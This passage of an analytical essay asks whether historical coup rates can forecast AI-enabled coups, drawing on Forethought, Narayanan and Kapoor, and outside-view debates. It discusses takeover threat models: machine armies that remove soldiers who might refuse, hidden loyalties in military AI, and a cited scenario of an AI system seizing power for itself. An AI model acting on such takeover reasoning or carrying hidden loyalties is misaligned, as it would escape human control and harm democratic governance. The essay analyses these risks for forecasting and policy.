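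Another objection starts from two premises from Forethought, that plotters have always needed many people's cooperation and that advanced AI could do those people's work. It adds that a past rate is a poor guide to events that arise in a different way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this last premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe a spectrum of cases. The past is a very reliable guide to coin tosses, estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, and the right reference class for geopolitical events is much less clear.

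The usual reply is that the second premise is a forecast, and that a president who wants to close Congress next year will still need troops. Davidson notes that leaders who concentrate power today also need an ideology or justification their supporters can rally behind, which limits how openly they can act. The objection is therefore weak for forecasts of the next two years but much stronger for the next thirty.

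People usually take this objection to mean that the risk is higher than history suggests, but the risk would be lower if the machines reliably defended the government.

The objection also weakens the reply about rich democracies. If coups there are rare because soldiers refuse to join, an obedient machine army would change that low rate more than any other part of the record. If they are rare because people in rich countries have little to gain from seizing power, the rate might stay low even with such an army, unless AI made control of the state much more valuable.

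### No company has ever seized a modern state

Historical rates are also hard to apply to Forethought's worry about the heads of AI companies, because no company has ever seized a modern state. Some people would conclude that the risk is close to zero, and others that it is unknown.

The lack of coups by arms manufacturers is reassuring only if they had many real opportunities to stage one. Davidson attributes it to their having no soldiers, and some companies that had or hired soldiers did use them against governments. Britain's East India Company had its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and won the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. In 1911 the banana trader Samuel Zemurray paid for an armed expedition that helped return a former president of Honduras to power, and the new government gave him generous concessions. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian private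 military company, occupied an army headquarters in the city of Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the advance and said he had not meant to overthrow the government.

No company in these cases seized a modern state for itself. Bengal was not a modern state, Zemurray installed a politician, and Prigozhin called off his march on Moscow. But the cases suggest that most companies have posed no threat because they lacked armed men. Anyone reassured by the lack of such seizures is therefore assuming that machines won't replace soldiers, which is the claim in dispute.

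### Probabilities without a sound class should not guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, which concerns forecasts of human extinction from AI, but much of their argument would also apply to coups. They start from the premise that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to justify any probability it acts on. They then argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI, so governments should not base policy on the probabilities. They conclude that the risk is unknown, not that it is low, though they suspect that published estimates are too high.

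Skeptics would accept a forecast of large asteroid impacts, even though none has happened in recorded history, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would change politics, and without one, estimates of the risk vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the median among forecasters with excellent records was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the forecasters gave almost zero.

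A good forecasting record doesn't show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below that, and even there their scores are very close. If the cautious forecaster's minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to show that the other is better grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two common scoring rules. With ε at 1%, that is about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

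That calculation covers a forecaster who predicts events of every kind. Testing two estimates of the same rare event takes far fewer cases. Davidson's thirty-year figures imply a yearly risk of 0.07% without AI and 0.35% with it. Over the 1,076 country-years of old democracies, the chance of seeing no breakdown is 47% at the lower rate and 2.3% at the higher one. Seeing none therefore favours the lower rate by about 20 to 1, or by less if the years are not independent. So a forecaster can justify the historical part of the forecast to a sceptic in a way that isn't possible for an estimate of extinction risk, but we have no record yet that could test the part that AI adds.

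Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, thinks that even events that seem unique can be usefully compared with classes of past events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of a Greek exit from the eurozone. No country had left the eurozone, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction is much further from any precedent. An AI-enabled coup probably falls between the two, since it would have the same aim and many of the same targets as an ordinary coup but use different means.

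Governments have to make decisions even without a good estimate of the risk, and a rough range may be enough. Suppose a safeguard costs a thousandth of the harm that a coup would do and removes half of the risk. It is worth having if the risk is above 0.2%, so an official who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 10% would both support it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such calculations can justify almost anything when the harm is close to infinite. This is a reasonable worry about extinction, but it would apply to a coup only if the new regime could last forever.

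Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Inspecting military AI for hidden loyalties would qualify, since the same inspection could catch sabotage by a foreign government. A reader commented on the essay that the risk could also be high, and that policies should work in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of some nearer developments, including military spending on AI, so they could accept a forecast of how soon armies will automate without accepting one of how likely a coup would then be.

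### The argument over the outside view

EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces these terms to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, while one taking the outside view looks at what happened in similar cases.

The best evidence for the outside view comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reviews the results of the winning team, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers. About an hour of training improved the accuracy of a randomly chosen group of the team's volunteers in all four years. Of the lessons that forecasters reported using, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. In an earlier study that Tetlock ran from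 1987 to 2003, simple rules beat every group of experts. Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting for the details.

This evidence covers a narrow range of questions. Most concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. A question about a coup in an old democracy over thirty years would fall far outside both limits. Kokotajlo notes that political events become much harder to predict five or more years ahead, though he still thought in 2019 that forecasters should use the outside view more than they naturally do.

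In 2005, researchers were already arguing over whether the outside view, which bases forecasts on similar past cases, works for unprecedented events. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed grouping all the events that someone had predicted would be unlike anything before, then counting how many had happened and how long they had taken. In the same mailing list exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied that if no class is obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call the result an outside view. He wanted many past cases nearly identical to the new one.

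In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky wrote that appeals to the outside view usually end in "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a class of past cases that supports its view. Someone sceptical of AI-enabled coups could choose past warnings that a new technology would destroy democracy, most of which proved wrong. Someone worried could choose inventions that let a few soldiers defeat many. *The Outside View isn’t magic* adds that past cases are most useful for correcting a known and lasting bias, such as people's optimism about how soon they will finish a project. Forecasts of damage to American democracy seem to have a similar bias, since Bright Line Watch's 69 past forecasts show that its experts are too pessimistic. No comparable record exists for forecasts of AI-enabled coups.

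In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the term. He lists things they call the outside view, including expert surveys, trends, intuitive priors and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and argues that the other methods get credit for a reputation that only reference classes have earned. A later reviewer replied that misuse isn't a good enough reason to abandon a useful distinction, and suggested asking people what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called that suggestion very sensible but still recommended dropping the term.

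His distinction between a reference class and an analogy is useful here, whatever terms people use. Powell and Thyne's 491 coup attempts are a reference class for the next attempt by army officers. They are at most an analogy for a coup by an automated army, which would involve similar aims but different weapons, so they do not provide a rate for such coups.

### Two past breaks

Past changes in how people seized and held power can show how useful a base rate would have been at the time. A forecaster in 1900 could have counted absolute monarchies, military rulers in Latin America, and leaders such as Napoleon III, the elected French president who seized full power in 1851 and ruled until 1870. These cases would have justified doubts about new democracies, and 27 of the 44 periods of democracy between the world wars did end in breakdown. But the earlier cases included no state in which a mass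 party and a secret police tried to control work, schooling and private life, so the forecaster would have expected more dictators but not totalitarian rule.

The forecaster would probably also have missed how long such a regime could last. The Soviet regime survived 74 years. If regimes end at 4.9% a year, the average rate for autocracies since 1946, the chance of lasting that long is about 2%. Using the typical 23-year lifespan of a dominant-party regime raises it to about 11%, but a forecaster in 1900 had no such class of regimes to draw on.

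Reasoning about causes did better in at least one case. In an 1889 letter, the Swiss historian Jacob Burckhardt warned of "terrible simplifiers" who would come to rule Europe by force. People remember the letter partly because he turned out to be right. In 1941 the American political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that modern weapons could put "specialists on violence" in charge of industrial societies, but in the United States elected civilians stayed in control. A fair test of this kind of reasoning would need both failed and successful warnings. Hanson proposed to collect them.

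Someone forecasting democratic breakdown in 1985 would have had much better data than AI forecasters have now and still gone wrong. Coups had ended far more democracies than elected leaders had, so soldiers looked like the main threat. Since the 2000s, takeovers by elected leaders have made up four in five of the downgrades Svolik studied. The forecaster would have known about such takeovers, including Ferdinand Marcos's declaration of martial law in the Philippines in 1972, but would have ranked the threat too low, mainly because nobody could count on coups becoming so much rarer.

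The forecaster in 1900 would have underestimated the worst outcome, while the one in 1985 would have overestimated the most familiar danger. Neither of the changes they would have missed involved machines that could replace soldiers. AI that could replace them might be a larger break from the past and could lead to larger errors.

### Partial uses of history

The historical rate is a lower bound on future risk only if the other causes of coups stay as they are and AI does nothing to prevent coups. Those assumptions may hold for the next few years but are unlikely to hold for the next thirty. Some people who accept the objections above still treat the rate as a lower bound because they think AI can only add to the existing risk. But the old coup rate turned out to be far too high as a forecast in 1985, for reasons unrelated to AI.

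Historical cases can also show how power changes hands without providing a rate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Ze Shen Chin, 2025) uses Chile's 1973 coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by an AI system acting for itself, as opposed to an AI-enabled coup, in which a person is in charge. Chin argues from this case that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with different aims, and that this is hard to prevent or reverse. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier, but popular support did not stop the army, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. Chin acknowledges that people carried out the whole coup and suggests that a capable AI could one day organise something similar remotely, but assigns no probability.

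Chile's 1973 coup is good evidence that a government with electoral support can fall within a day. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because Chile had plenty of warning. A tank regiment had attacked the presidential palace that June, and in August the lower house of Congress accused the government of breaking the constitution. Chile's generals also already commanded the army, whereas an AI would first have to gain control of weapons or of people who had them. Chile provides no evidence about that step, which is the most disputed part of the scenario. A single successful coup also can't show how often such attempts succeed. Using the French generals' revolt of 1961 as the precedent would instead suggest that a president's broadcast can be enough to stop a coup.

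The most defensible use of history may be to check estimates that come from reasoning about the technology itself. A forecaster who thinks AI will make coups easy can apply the same reasoning to an earlier technology and see whether it would have been right. By 1920, tanks and aircraft let a few crews overpower many infantrymen. If stronger weapons made coups more likely, coups should have become more common in the countries that built the most tanks and aircraft. But the United States and Britain had no successful coups, and France, which had also built many tanks by 1918, kept its democracy until the German invasion of 1940. An argument for AI-enabled coups that depends only on the power of the weapons therefore fails the check, but one that depends on removing the crews, who could refuse to take part, does not, because no earlier weapon removed them.
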